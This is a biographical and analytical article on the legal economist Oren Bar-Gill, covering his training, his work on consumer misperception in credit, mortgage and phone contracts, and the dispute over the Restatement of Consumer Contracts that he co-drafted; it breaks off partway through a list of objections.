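# Oren Bar-Gill: his career and his work on consumer contracts and algorithms

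## Training and academic posts

Oren Bar-Gill (born 1975) is an Israeli-American legal scholar and economist who studies how sellers profit from what consumers misunderstand. He teaches at New York University (NYU) School of Law, where he was previously on the faculty from 2005 to 2014. He spent the next 11 years at Harvard Law School and, according to NYU Law's *Consumer Mindset*, returned to NYU in July 2025. He wrote *Seduction by Contract* (2012) and, with the Harvard law professor Cass Sunstein, *Algorithmic Harm* (2025). He was also one of three Reporters, the scholars who draft the text, for the American Law Institute's Restatement of the law of consumer contracts.

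### The ideas behind the work

Bar-Gill's field is law and economics, which uses economics to study how legal rules affect people's incentives and welfare. For example, a judge may want to strike out very harsh terms in the credit contracts of a furniture shop in a poor neighborhood because they are unfair to buyers. A scholar of law and economics asks how the shop will respond. In The Law School Magazine's *Introducing Oren Bar-Gill* (2005), Bar-Gill answered that a seller who may not use such terms "might simply decide not to sell there at all", leaving the people the judge meant to protect unable to buy furniture on credit from that shop. Whether this happens in a given town depends on the facts, since a shop that earns well above its costs may stay and accept a smaller profit. The argument also depends on the assumption that the buyers knew what they were agreeing to.

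Bar-Gill has spent most of his career questioning that second assumption, using behavioral economics, which takes into account the systematic mistakes that psychologists have measured. When some buyers guess too high and others too low, their errors roughly cancel out across a market, but a seller can design a price around errors that lean the same way. In Harvard Law School's *At the intersection of law, contracts, and human behavior*, an interview from his first years at Harvard, Bar-Gill gave the examples of a "free" phone that comes with a two-year contract and a credit offer with no interest for the first year. He said that people know they will pay in the end and take the offers anyway. He attributed this to myopia (giving the present more weight than the future) and to optimism, the belief that the later fees will fall on somebody else. Credit Slips' *Welcome to Oren Bar-Gill* (2007),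 a blog post introducing him as a guest author, placed him within the law and economics school but noted that he does not assume people always act rationally.

Most of the mistakes he studies arise in consumer contracts. A consumer contract is a contract between a business and an individual buyer, usually on standard terms that the business wrote and the buyer does not read. Not reading them is often sensible, because the terms are long, the purchase may be small, and the buyer cannot change them. Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler (2024) write in *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts* that studying the terms is neither rational nor feasible for most consumers, and that this gives businesses an opportunity for abuse.

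A buyer who skips the terms may still have a fair idea of what the product will cost and what it will do. Problems arise from misperception, which in Bar-Gill's work means any mistake about a product's benefit or total price that changes what a consumer will pay for it. Suppose a phone plan is worth $800 to a customer over two years but will cost her $900 with fees. She should turn it down, but if she expects never to exceed her monthly allowance and so puts the total at $700, she signs and ends up $100 worse off. Another customer who would gain from the plan may overestimate the fees and refuse it. The seller has good reason to correct that mistake because it loses a sale, but no such reason to correct a mistake that leads to one.

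Competition does not automatically solve this. It protects buyers because they leave sellers with worse offers, but buyers who misjudge the offers may leave the wrong seller. Bar-Gill made this point in a talk at the American Law Institute's annual meeting, reported by NYU Law (2011). He said that consumers' imperfect rationality interferes with market forces, and that when a market fails in this way, "it makes sense to ask what the law can do to help."

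### From Haifa to two doctorates

Bar-Gill finished high school in Haifa in 1992, majoring in computers and electronics. He had won a place in Israel's Academic Reserves Program, which lets students defer compulsory military service until after their studies. He planned to attend the Technion, the technical university in Haifa, and then serve in an army engineering post. He switched to law because he wanted to be a judge, an ambition he later described to The Law School Magazine as a naive desire to make a difference.

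Bar-Gill soon lost that ambition at Tel Aviv University's law school. He came to think that judges spend most of their time finding facts and comparatively little on analytical legal reasoning. He granted that fact-finding is very important, but it was "not the intellectual exercise I wanted". He took a joint course in law and economics instead. Tel Aviv University's *Curriculum Vitae* for him lists a B.A. in economics in 1995, followed in 1996 by an LL.B. (the first degree in law) and an M.A. in law and economics. From 1992 to 1996 he held a full scholarship that the university reserved for its top 30 students across all disciplines.

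The military service he had put off began in 1997, in the legal department of the Israel Defense Forces. He worked on appeals under the chief military prosecutor. Harvard Law School, in announcing his later appointment there, gave the dates of this service as 1997 to 1999 and mentioned criminal, administrative and constitutional proceedings, with appearances before the Israeli Supreme Court and the army's own Court of Appeals. Bar-Gill took an unusual lesson from it. Many criminal litigators regard the prosecutor's power as a bad thing. He told The Law School Magazine that anyone who really wants to help defendants should become a prosecutor, because the prosecutor decides how to frame the charges and which sentence to request. (The same power would serve a harsh prosecutor just as well, of course.)

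By then he was already working on a doctorate in economics. His CV lists a dissertation scholarship from Tel Aviv University from 1998 to 2000, which overlapped with his army service. In 2000 he moved to Boston to study at Harvard Law School, with a Fulbright fellowship among other support, and he earned an LL.M. (Master of Laws) in 2001. He received his Ph.D. from Tel Aviv in 2002. In 2005 he completed an S.J.D., Harvard's research doctorate in law, with a dissertation called "Essays in Law and Economics".

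Bar-Gill's Ph.D. dissertation was titled "Law, Public Policy and Endogenous Preferences". Economists usually treat what people want as given, but preferences are endogenous when the thing under study, in this case the law, changes them. A ban on smoking in restaurants, for instance, makes smoking less convenient, and after some years it may also leave fewer people who want to smoke. This makes it harder to judge a law by how well it satisfies people's wants, because the result may depend on whether one uses their wants from before the law or after it. Bar-Gill published two papers in this area with the economist Chaim Fershtman, in 2004 and 2005. His consumer work is mostly about buyers who misjudge how well a product will meet their wants, or at what price, which can happen even when those wants stay fixed.

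### NYU, Harvard and NYU again

Between his two doctorates, from 2002 to 2004, Bar-Gill was a fellow of Harvard's Society of Fellows, which supports early-career scholars in research of their own choosing. He joined NYU's law faculty as an assistant professor in January 2005. According to The Law School Magazine, he published 11 papers in his first four years in the United States and had five more on the way.

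According to his CV, he became an associate professor in 2007, a full professor in 2009 and the Evelyn and Harold Meltzer Professor of Law and Economics in 2013. He also directed a fellowship program in law, economics and business from 2006 until he left the law school, and helped run its Center for Law, Economics and Organization from 2009 to 2013.

Bar-Gill joined Harvard Law School as a professor of law on July 1, 2014. Martha Minow, then the dean, called him a pioneer in "bringing psychological realism into the economic analysis of law". He later became the William J. Friedman and Alicia Townsend Friedman Professor of Law and Economics, an appointment marked by a 2017 lecture titled "Frontiers of Consumer Law", according to Harvard Law School's *Bar-Gill receives honor from American Law and Economics Association*. He held the chair until he left Harvard. In his last years there, he and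 Sunstein also directed an initiative on artificial intelligence and the law, which dates to July 2023 according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Oren Bar-Gill* page.

He kept up his connection with Tel Aviv University throughout. He was a visiting professor there in the fall of 2006 and became a Sackler Fellow of the university in 2017. A Tel Aviv University faculty page from his Harvard period, *Prof. Oren Bar-Gill*, describes him as a visiting professor who taught there in the semesters when he was not teaching at Harvard.

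He returned to NYU as a visitor in the fall of 2024, and in January 2025 NYU Law (2025) announced that he would return permanently as a tenured professor of law from the 2025–26 academic year. He told the law school that he was coming back because he loved the people there: "I realized that I missed them and that I wanted to be back." His co-authors at NYU include Florencia Marotta-Wurgler, who drafted the Restatement with him and Omri Ben-Shahar of the University of Chicago, and Kevin Davis, who shared the best-paper prize described below.

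### Work outside consumer contracts

Bar-Gill has also written on subjects outside consumer markets. He wrote with Oren Gazal (2006) and later with Ben-Shahar (2009) on plea bargaining, in which a defendant admits guilt in return for a lighter charge or sentence and the prosecutor's discretion matters a great deal. He and Ben-Shahar, his former teacher, also wrote a group of papers on duress, the rule that lets a person escape a promise made under threat. In them they consider, as economists do, whether the threat was credible, i.e. whether the person making it would really have carried it out. He has run experiments with Christoph Engel on how people bargain over things in which nobody holds a property right, and has done theoretical work on weak ownership rights with the economist Nicola Persico. His other papers cover libel, search warrants, negligence and the deterrence of crime.

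In "The Value of Giving Away Secrets" (2003), a paper on intellectual property, Bar-Gill and Gideon Parchomovsky argued that inventors prefer narrow patent protection, combined with disclosure of what they know, even though a broader patent would let them exclude more people from using their inventions. The argument is easiest to understand where inventions build on one another. A second firm that could improve on the first inventor's device may never start if a broad patent will allow the inventor to demand most of the gain once the improvement exists. If part of the knowledge is free for anyone to use, the firm can go ahead, and its improvement may raise the value of whatever the first inventor still owns. The argument is weaker for a product that is easy to copy and hard to improve, because the inventor gives up protection and gets little in return.

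### Recognition

In February 2011 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practicing lawyers and scholars that publishes the Restatements, gave Bar-Gill its Young Scholars Medal, a new award that year. Law school deans nominated more than 70 professors, all in their first decade of teaching, and a committee led by William Fletcher, a federal appeals judge, picked two, according to NYU Law's *Oren Bar-Gill is one of the first recipients of a new American* (2011). The other was Jeanne Fromer, then at Fordham, for work on patents and copyright. The medal came with $5,000 and an invitation to speak at the institute's annual meeting, according to Harvard Law School's *Bar-Gill, Fromer honored with American Law Institute award*. The institute now calls it the Early Career Scholars Medal.

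The institute wanted to reward practical scholarship that could improve the law, and it honored Bar-Gill for matching particular legal remedies to particular problems in the markets for cell phones, subprime mortgages and credit cards. By then, the Federal Communications Commission had invited him to present the findings of "Mobile Misperceptions" (2009), his article on cell phones with Rebecca Stone. He also advised the staff drafting new rules for telecommunications services, and the commission cited the article in a notice of proposed rules in October 2010. This is good evidence that officials took the work seriously, though the citation does not show how much the article changed the rules.

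In May 2018, the American Law and Economics Association announced that Bar-Gill and Davis had won its best-paper prize for 2017 for "(Mis)perceptions of Law in Consumer Markets". The paper extends the idea of misperception from products to the law. Bar-Gill explained in the Harvard interview that a shopper cannot tell by looking at food how the producer handled it, so she trusts that a regulator or a court has kept the worst practices out. If she overestimates that protection, she may pay for a degree of safety she is not getting. Bar-Gill and Davis ask how lawmakers should adjust the law once they know consumers misunderstand it.

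In 2013, his last full year at NYU before he moved to Harvard, Bar-Gill received the Podell Distinguished Teaching Award and a "Teacher of the Year" award from the Association of American Law Schools. He has been an associate editor of the journal *Behavioral Science & Policy* since 2010 and sat on the editorial board of the *Journal of Consumer Policy* from 2016 to 2020. He was a director of the American Law and Economics Association from 2010 to 2013, and he is listed in the program of its *Thirty-Sixth Annual Meeting* (2026) as one of the four members of the organizing committee.

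## Seduction by Contract and the regulation of consumer credit

Many consumer contracts offer the buyer something attractive at the start and put off much of the cost. In *Seduction by Contract* (2012), Bar-Gill tried to explain why sellers in very different markets write contracts this way. He had been working on the question since "Seduction by Plastic" (2004), which argued that competition leads credit card companies to exploit borrowers' biases, especially their tendency to underestimate how much they will borrow. The article's abstract describes the method he later applied to mortgages and phones: "pricing patterns can be used as indicators of a behavioral market failure". If a pricing scheme makes little sense for customers who know what they will pay but earns a lot from customers who guess wrong, it is some evidence that customers do guess wrong. Pricing schemes can have other explanations,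 so in each market Bar-Gill also asks whether one of those fits better.

### How competition rewards a mistake

Bar-Gill summarized the book's theory in a chapter of the Swedish Competition Authority's *The Pros and Cons of Consumer Protection* (2012). Sellers attract customers by offering what looks to them like the largest benefit net of price. A seller has to improve the product or lower the price if customers judge accurately, but making the price look lower may be enough if they tend to err in the same direction.

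Suppose a credit card is worth $60 a year to a consumer. It has an annual fee of $50 and a fee of $25 for each late payment. She will pay late twice, so the card will cost her $100, or $40 more than it is worth to her. But she takes it because she expects always to pay on time and so to pay only $50. If another company offered the same card for $55 with no late fees, she would be $5 better off with it than with no card, but she would turn it down because she expects the first card to cost less.

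Competition may well bring the $100 down without solving the problem. Suppose the card costs $80 a year to provide. Companies will cut the annual fee, the price customers look at, to $30 and cover the other $50 with late fees, leaving themselves no unusual profit. The consumer expects to pay $30 but actually pays $80 for a card worth $60 to her, so she loses $20 on a card she should not have bought at any price that covers its cost.

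Bar-Gill argues that competition can even be worse than monopoly in this respect. A monopolist may offer a good product even if its customers do not notice the merits, but a company with rivals will lose those customers to whoever offers the product that looks better. He calls the result a behavioral market failure and adds it to the two that economists already recognize: costs that fall on outsiders, and information that only one side has.

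The theory also predicts that contracts will be complex and will delay costs. In a post for his publisher's blog, Bar-Gill linked delayed costs to myopia and optimism, and complexity to the difficulty of remembering many separate prices and adding them up. Complexity also makes comparison shopping harder, which weakens competition. When sellers lower the prices people notice and raise the ones they overlook, prices no longer reflect costs, so people choose the wrong products and use them too much or too little.

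### When sellers correct mistakes

Sellers correct consumers' mistakes when those mistakes cost them sales, for example when consumers underrate a better product. In *Making Credit Safer* (2008), Bar-Gill and Elizabeth Warren, then a Harvard law professor and later a US senator, explain why this incentive is much weaker when every company's product has the same flaw. The first company to remove the flaw must pay to explain to consumers why this matters, and its rivals can then remove it too and win some of those customers. A manufacturer may have a patent, or a head start of months or years while rivals redesign their products, but a card company has no patent and its rivals can copy a new contract term in weeks.

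Bar-Gill and Warren's main example is Citibank. After complaints from consumer groups and investigations by Congress, it announced that it would end its practice of changing interest rates at any time and would drop universal default, which lets a card company raise a customer's rate because of trouble with some other debt. It won praise, but within two years it announced that universal default would return. An executive said the company had hoped customers would "vote with their feet" and that the results were disappointing. Bar-Gill and Warren conclude that even the country's largest card issuer could not teach consumers to prefer a safer card. But customers may have understood the change and cared more about rewards or the ordinary interest rate.

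Lenders can often tell careful customers from the rest, so they can offer good terms to the careful ones alone. This weakens the argument, often made by economists, that a market needs only some careful shoppers because sellers who can't identify them must offer everyone good terms. Bar-Gill and Warren repeat a story from Congressman Bernie Sanders about a card company that raised every customer's rate by two percentage points. When a few customers called to complain, the company apologized and reversed the increase for them, while everyone else kept paying it.

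Independent advice on credit cards has limits too. *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that tests products, covered 36 lawnmowers and similar machines in one report, while Bank of America alone offered more than 400 credit cards. A lender could also change a card's terms after issuing it, whereas a lawnmower stays the same after purchase.

### Credit cards, mortgages and phones

The book applies this theory to three markets. In the credit card market, companies attract customers with low introductory rates and rewards, and earn money later from interest, late fees and other charges. Bar-Gill and Warren write that lenders often estimate a customer's chance of triggering a penalty more accurately than the customer does. They cite a survey in which only a third of applicants had researched the available cards before applying, and nearly half had applied on the spur of the moment. PYMNTS's *What's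 Next with the Consumer Financial Protection Board* cites their finding that people who carry expensive card debt while keeping money in low-yielding accounts lose $200 a year. Some of them may want the cash for emergencies, so not all of this is a mistake.

The second market is subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit records. Many had low payments at first and much higher ones later. On a $200,000 loan, a borrower who pays only interest owes about $1,167 a month at 7% and $1,667 at 10%. Such a loan can suit someone with good reason to expect a higher income, but it also attracts someone who is merely optimistic. In a 2009 article, Bar-Gill argued that these contracts were a response to borrowers' imperfect rationality, not the result of a lack of competition among lenders. According to *Rationality's Reach*, Badawi's (2014) review of the book, Bar-Gill also finds it unlikely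 that fully informed borrowers could gain from terms such as balloon payments (large sums due at the end of a loan).

The most detailed evidence comes from cell phones. Bar-Gill and Stone (2009), in *Mobile Misperceptions*, studied the three-part tariff, which was then the usual way to price a phone plan. It consists of a monthly fee, a number of minutes that the fee pays for, and a charge for every minute beyond that number. They give an example to show why carriers would choose it:

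- Serving a customer costs $10 a month plus 10 cents a minute.
- Customers value each minute at 40 cents until they have talked as much as they want to.
- Half of them want 300 minutes and half want 100, but all of them expect to want 200.

A carrier could charge its costs, $10 a month and 10 cents a minute. It could instead charge $10 for 200 minutes and 40 cents for each extra minute, which brings in the same amount on average. The table shows what customers gain each month under the two tariffs, and what they expect to gain.

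| | Cost-based tariff: expected gain | Cost-based tariff: real gain | Three-part tariff: expected gain | Three-part tariff: real gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy user (300 minutes) | $50 | $80 | $70 | $70 |
| Light user (100 minutes) | $50 | $20 | $70 | $30 |

Everyone expects to be $20 better off under the three-part tariff, so a carrier that sets its prices equal to its costs will lose all its customers. The total actual gain is the same under both tariffs, but heavy users pay $10 more under the three-part tariff and light users pay $10 less. In this example the mistake only moves money from heavy users to light users, but in a real market it can also lead people to buy the wrong plan.

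To find out how often this happens, Bar-Gill and Stone used billing records for 3,730 subscribers of one carrier from September 2001 to May 2003. The carrier offered four plans, from 200 minutes for $30 to 500 minutes for $50, with extra minutes at 40 cents each. Subscribers exceeded their allowance about 17% of the time, by a third on average. They stayed below it 81% of the time, and in those months they used only 47% of their minutes. Bar-Gill and Stone then calculated what each of the 3,456 people who had kept a plan for at least ten months would have paid on the other plans.

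They report that over 65% of consumers chose the wrong plan, though the share varied by plan. About 74% of those on the $30 plan had the cheapest of the four for their level of use, compared with 21% of those on the $40 plan. In the $40 group, 27% would have saved about $102 a year on the $30 plan, and 16% would have saved about $103 on the $50 plan. Most of the others would have saved about $33 on the $35 plan.

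Bar-Gill and Stone estimate that three-part tariffs cost American consumers $11.92 billion a year. That is only about $48 for each phone owner, but they think 42.5 million people were losing at least 20% of their yearly bill, or about $146 each. These national figures are rough because they are based on one carrier's records from several years earlier. Bar-Gill and Stone also count a choice as a mistake whenever another plan would have been cheaper, though even a careful customer cannot know exactly how much she will talk next year.

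The claim that customers were often caught by surprise has better support. *Cellular Service Demand*, a study of student accounts at a US university from 2002 to 2004, found that subscribers on three-part tariffs exceeded their allowance 16% of the time. According to Bar-Gill and Stone, carriers required phone makers to disable a call timer that would have let customers keep track of their minutes.

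The market partly corrected itself. By 2008 the major carriers were offering unlimited plans, which appealed to people who had received large bills for extra minutes. Bar-Gill and Stone point out that customers learn from such bills about only one of two mistakes, underestimating their use. Someone who overestimates her use, paying for 400 minutes and using 150, gets no such bill and may keep overpaying for years.

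### The case for a new regulator

In *Making Credit Safer*, Bar-Gill and Warren compare loans with toasters. Safety rules cover a toaster's wiring, so a shopper does not need to check it and can concentrate on price and features. Bar-Gill and Warren wanted similar minimum standards for credit. They argued that no existing regulator was likely to set them, because none had both the power and the motivation.

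The banking agencies held the power, and their main job was to keep banks sound, which in practice meant keeping them profitable. One, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks and collects fees from them. When three large banks moved to its supervision in 2004 and 2005, its fee revenue rose by 15%, so it had reason to fear that strict rules would drive banks to another regulator. When California required card companies to tell customers how long it would take to clear a debt by making minimum payments, the banks sued, and the Comptroller's office took their side. The Federal Trade Commission had consumer protection as a central mission but no authority over banks. Companies outside federal supervision made 52% of subprime mortgages in 2005.

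Bar-Gill and Warren proposed making one federal agency responsible for all consumer credit, either a new Financial Product Safety Commission or a division of an existing agency. It would set rules in advance rather than leave judges to deal with harm afterwards, and the same rules would apply to a loan whoever sold it. They admitted that authority alone would not be enough and that they had not worked out how to keep the agency motivated. They responded to the worry that the industry might capture a single regulator by arguing that consumer groups could oppose the banks more easily in one place than in many state legislatures.

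The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010, closely resembles this proposal. Richard Epstein, an NYU colleague of Bar-Gill's who thought the bureau should not exist, wrote in *Richard Epstein on The Dangerous Allure of Behavioral Economics* that few academic publications had had as much direct influence on the law as the article. But it was only one of several influences. Warren had already proposed such a commission in a magazine essay in 2007, and the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, put forward a plan for a single regulator of business conduct in 2008. The financial crisis then made reform urgent, and Warren (2009) argued for it in Congress, saying in *Regulatory Restructuring* that "the credit market is broken". The article arguably gave the bureau much of its academic justification. Warren and Bar-Gill did not always agree afterwards, and she later opposed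 the draft Restatement that he helped to write. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the bureau's staff, and Congress cut the limit on its funding by nearly half.

### Telling people how they will use a product

Bar-Gill helped make the case for a powerful regulator, but he usually prefers disclosure mandates, which legally require sellers to give consumers specified information. He told Harvard Law School that he would first try tools that help markets work, and turn to heavier ones if those failed.

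Bar-Gill wants sellers to tell customers about their own use of a product, not simply to disclose more. Sellers already disclose more than most people can read, and nearly all of it describes the product. A customer who knows that extra minutes cost 40 cents each cannot work out her bill unless she also knows how many she will use. The carrier may know this better than she does, because it has her records. Bar-Gill and Stone therefore proposed that carriers tell each customer how many minutes she used and what she really paid for each. Someone who pays $40 for 400 minutes may think she is paying 10 cents a minute, but if she uses 188 of them, she is paying about 21 cents. The carrier would also tell her which of its other plans would have cost less, and warn her when she was about to run out of minutes.

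Bar-Gill wants people choosing between companies to see a single figure, such as the total yearly cost of a phone, that combines the prices with the customer's own pattern of use. More detailed information would go to comparison services. A customer could get her records from her carrier in electronic form and pass them to a service that has information on every plan on the market, so she would not need to understand the data herself. He later suggested, in *Algorithmic Price Discrimination* (2019), that disclosures and even price caps could differ from person to person.

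Later research gives some support for warnings. Chen, Jiang and Shah (2022) modeled a rule that requires carriers to tell customers when they have used up their allowance. In their simulation, carriers responded by lowering monthly fees, reducing allowances and charging less for extra minutes, and both carriers and customers gained. The result depends on how carriers change their prices. A carrier that made up for lost overage charges by raising its monthly fee could leave customers worse off.

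### Objections from Epstein and Badawi

Epstein and Bar-Gill had been arguing since before Bar-Gill's article with Warren. In 2006 Epstein accepted that people have biases, but said the important question was how far they overcome them through experience, feedback and advice. Bar-Gill (2008) replied that sellers may have no reason to help when a whole industry shares a flaw. He said that theory allows for either outcome, so one has to look at the evidence market by market. This reply is modest, but it commits him to the kind of work he did with Stone, and it allows that Epstein may be right about some markets.

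Epstein's later criticism targeted the comparison with toasters. He argued that toasters and cars had become safer mainly because of better technology and consumer demand. Deaths per mile driven had fallen more than tenfold since 1925, and much of the fall came before Congress passed its main car safety law in 1966. News of a dangerous product spreads quickly, he said, while lawsuits over product defects have often made matters worse. He also thought that regulators have their own biases, and that people worried about credit cards can switch to debit cards.

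The point about lawsuits does little to weaken the proposal, because Bar-Gill and Warren wanted rules set in advance, and Epstein himself allowed that a small amount of such regulation might work. The point about feedback is more serious. Bar-Gill and Warren's article answers that an exploding toaster is hard to miss, while a borrower may never learn which term in her contract cost her money. Debit cards don't help someone who needs to borrow.

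Epstein also warned that the Credit CARD Act of 2009, which restricted several card fees and practices, was already leading to higher fees. But comparisons of card contracts before and after the Act's rules took effect show that late fees and charges for exceeding a credit limit fell substantially, while annual fees and interest rates on purchases changed little.

Adam Badawi, then a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, was more sympathetic, but he doubted Bar-Gill had found the main problem with complex contracts. He preferred an explanation that does not depend on bias. Sellers know that sensible consumers do not read contracts, so they offer the worst terms the law allows, and consumers correctly assume the terms are bad. Everyone might be better off with better terms at a slightly higher price, but no seller can communicate to consumers that its terms are better. Badawi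 thought this problem affects all consumers, whereas optimism affects only some. If he is right, telling people the terms are bad will not help much, because they already assume so.

Bar-Gill can accept much of this, since he and Warren had written that consumers stay uninformed partly because information is hard to acquire. A single total price also makes a contract easier to understand, so it should help rational customers as well as biased ones. But it covers only what can be expressed as a price. A customer can't learn from a total yearly cost that she has given up her right to sue, so Badawi's objection still holds for terms like that.

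Badawi agreed that people underestimate later costs, but he saw this as a problem of weak will. A customer who knows about the late fee but believes she will be more disciplined than other people may not change her mind when she learns how often they pay it. Bar-Gill and Stone had made a similar point about figures for the average customer, which is one reason they wanted carriers to show people their own records. A customer who has paid late six times in the past year will find it harder to believe that she never pays late. She may still believe that next year will be different, in which case Bar-Gill's order of remedies leads to the heavier regulation he would rather not start with.

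## The Restatement of Consumer Contracts and the dispute over it

Bar-Gill drafted the Restatement of Consumer Contracts with Omri Ben-Shahar and Florencia Marotta-Wurgler. A main concern of the Restatement is non-price terms, such as a clause that takes away a customer's right to sue. The American Law Institute (ALI) invited them to write it in 2012, approved it in 2022 and published it in 2024. In between, consumer advocates and business groups both tried to stop it.

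### The institute and its Reporters

The ALI has about 4,000 members, who join by invitation, according to The Intercept (2020). Its Restatements summarize common law, the law that judges make case by case. Most American contract law is common law and varies from state to state, so a judge facing a new question may consult a Restatement to see how courts elsewhere have answered it, though she need not follow it. The ALI also publishes Principles, which recommend what the law ought to be. A Restatement can adopt one position where courts disagree, but it has to start from what they have decided. Much of the later dispute was about whether the Restatement of Consumer Contracts started from those decisions.

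Each section of a Restatement consists of a short rule (the "black letter"), followed by comments, examples and notes on the cases. Advisers comment on the Reporters' drafts, and the ALI's Council must approve a draft before the members vote on it at an annual meeting.

Bar-Gill's two colleagues also study whether consumer law works. Ben-Shahar had co-written a book on why disclosure mandates fail, and Marotta-Wurgler had studied whether people read the fine print online. In *A Companion Guide to the Restatement of Consumer Contracts* (2025), the three describe themselves as outsiders to the ALI. Until then they had mostly relied on other people's Restatements to learn what the law was.

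### One subscription under the rules

Suppose a customer signs up for online fitness classes. She can pay $25 a month and leave whenever she likes, or $15 a month if she commits to a year and accepts a $90 fee for leaving early. She chooses the second. She clicks a button beside a notice that terms of service apply, but does not open the link to them. One of the terms sends every dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court and bars customers from joining together in a class action.

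Under section 2 of the Restatement, a company's terms bind a consumer who did not read them if she had reasonable notice of them and a reasonable opportunity to review them before she agreed to the purchase. The company may send its terms after she has paid if it warned her that they were coming and she can still cancel without unreasonable cost. If it wants to change the terms later, section 3 requires it to notify her and let her keep the old ones.

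The Reporters saw little point in a stricter rule on how consumers agree to terms. They thought consumers would not read the terms even if a company made them scroll through every page and tick a box at the end. They therefore relied mainly on courts to protect consumers afterwards by striking out abusive terms. In early drafts they called this exchange, easy agreement in return for court scrutiny, a "grand bargain", a phrase they later dropped.

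Courts can refuse to enforce a grossly unfair term under the doctrine of unconscionability. A term is substantively unconscionable if it unreasonably favors the business, and procedurally unconscionable if the customer accepted it through unfair surprise or for lack of a meaningful choice. According to *Preparing for the Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts* (Turetsky, 2022), courts in many states require both elements, but under the Restatement one is sometimes enough.

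The Reporters used economics to make the procedural element more precise. They suggest that judges ask whether a term affects the decisions of a substantial number of consumers. If it does, a company with a harsh version of the term will lose customers, and a court has less reason to step in. The $90 exit fee meets this test because the customer accepted it to get a lower price. Hardly anyone chooses a fitness service by its arbitration clause, so a court could find that clause procedurally unconscionable. The Restatement presumes that standard terms in general are procedurally unconscionable.

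The customer would normally still have to show that the arbitration clause was unfair in substance, and even if she did, she might lose under federal law. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrides state law on agreements that combine arbitration with a ban on class actions. According to Turetsky, the Reporters take no position on how far federal law overrides the state rules they restate.

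The other main tool is the rule against deception in section 7. Suppose the sign-up page had promised that she could cancel at any time, and the $90 fee appeared only in the terms behind the link. This might not be fraud, because the company did disclose the fee, but it is deceptive under section 7. A court can then refuse to enforce the fee or the whole contract, and under section 8 the promise binds the company. Section 7 also covers a seller who stresses one part of a price so heavily that customers overlook the total. Bar-Gill described similar pricing in *Seduction by Contract*.

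### Counting the cases

Reporters have traditionally read the leading decisions of each state's highest court and judged for themselves which were the most influential. Bar-Gill and his colleagues thought this left too much to the drafters' opinions, and many questions about online contracts had been decided by few of those courts. They therefore tried to collect every available state and federal decision, published or unpublished, on six disputed questions. They coded each decision's facts, outcome and reasoning, and counted how often courts in other states had cited it, because those courts were free to ignore it.

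One question was whether a privacy policy posted on a website is a contract. Law teachers often relied on a 2004 case against Northwest Airlines, in which a federal court held that it was not. The Reporters found 51 decisions from 2004 to 2015. In 35 of them the court accepted that a privacy policy could be a contract, and in five it refused. In the other 11 the claim failed for another reason, for instance because the plaintiff could not show a measurable loss. The Reporters concluded that courts were seven times as likely to accept that a privacy policy could be a contract as to reject it, and that they had become more likely to accept it over time. If a privacy policy is a contract, a customer can sue a company that breaks its privacy promises, but the company can also argue that she agreed to whatever data collection the policy describes.

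Gregory Klass, a contracts scholar at Georgetown, tried to reproduce this count in *Empiricism and Privacy Policies in the Restatement of Consumer Contract Law*. He found that only 15 of the 51 decisions addressed the question at all, and that the ratio among them was less than three to one. In many of the others, the company had cited its policy as a defense against a privacy claim, and the court asked whether the user had consented under tort law or a statute rather than whether she had made a contract. About two-thirds of the 51 decisions were on motions to dismiss, where a judge decides only whether a claim is strong enough to go forward. Klass also found that most of the trend dated from before 2010.

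Adam Levitin, also at Georgetown, and seven other ALI members involved in the project then reread the two largest sets of cases, 186 in all, without looking at the Reporters' coding. One set dealt with changes to existing contracts and the other with "clickwrap", terms that a customer accepts by clicking a button. Levitin, Kim and colleagues, in *The Replication Crisis of the Draft Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, judged nearly two-thirds of the first set and nearly half of the second irrelevant. Martha Ertman gave the details in a review for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship:

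- Of 88 cases on contract changes, 34 were left. Courts had decided 26 of the discarded cases under statutes, such as state laws on credit cards, and not under common law.
- Of 98 clickwrap cases, 53 were left. Sixteen of the discarded ones were disputes between two businesses. Courts had refused to enforce the terms in 11% of the remaining cases, compared with 2% in the Reporters' count.

In *Reporters’ Statement Concerning Research Methods*, the Reporters, Bar-Gill, Ben-Shahar and Marotta-Wurgler, replied that their critics had confirmed their results. They pointed out that courts had still accepted privacy policies as contracts in 11 of Klass's 15 cases and enforced the terms in 89% of Levitin's clickwrap cases. In the other 11%, they said, the business had not given the notice or the chance to review that section 2 requires, so the customer would have won under their rule too. They admitted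 a few errors, including a case they had counted twice, but called them inconsequential.

They were right that the majority survived the recounts. But 11 decisions against four, mostly early rulings by federal trial judges, are much weaker support than 35 against five, and federal judges cannot settle a state's contract law. The evidence is weakest for contract changes. Of the 34 cases that Levitin's group kept, 82% involved a contract that already allowed the business to change it, and 88% involved an attempt to force a customer into arbitration, which federal law strongly favors.

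The errors also matter less if the counts were only a check on the rules than if the rules were based on them, so it is understandable that neither side gave way on how the counts were used. In 2019 the Reporters called them a "safety check" on rules they had found by reading the leading cases in the usual way. Levitin objected, in Credit Slips' *ALI Consumer Contracts Restatement* (2019), that the early drafts had relied on the counts alone. The Reporters had indeed written in 2017 that they based the rules on these findings, though with other support from the cases.

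Some scholars outside the project thought the Reporters had stated the law correctly. McGowan (2019) argued in *Consumer Contracts and the Restatement Project* that the rules on forming a contract were reasonably settled, and that the critics could name few cases that consumers had won but would have lost under the draft. Berman (2020) agreed with the Reporters about where the law of consent was heading and thought consumer advocates were criticizing the wrong part of the draft.

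### Objections from consumer advocates

In October 2018 the Consumer Federation of America (2018) and more than 30 other organizations asked the ALI's Council to reject the draft and appoint new Reporters. They thought the protections were too weak to make up for the loose rules on consent. A court that ruled against a business would usually just strike the offending term or replace it with a milder one, so the business risked little by including it. Consumers Union (2018) worried that a Restatement might freeze the law just as courts and legislatures were beginning to respond to one-sided online contracts.

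The best-known attack came a week before the members were due to vote. On May 14, 2019, the New York Attorney General (2019) and 22 counterparts wrote to them that the draft gave up the requirement of mutual assent in return for protections that would rarely help anyone. They made three main arguments:

- Assent still protects people. Courts regularly refuse to enforce terms that a business has failed to communicate clearly.
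- Courts rarely find a contract unconscionable. Here the attorneys general cited "Making Credit Safer", in which Bar-Gill and Warren had themselves observed that judges were very cautious about using the doctrine against credit contracts.
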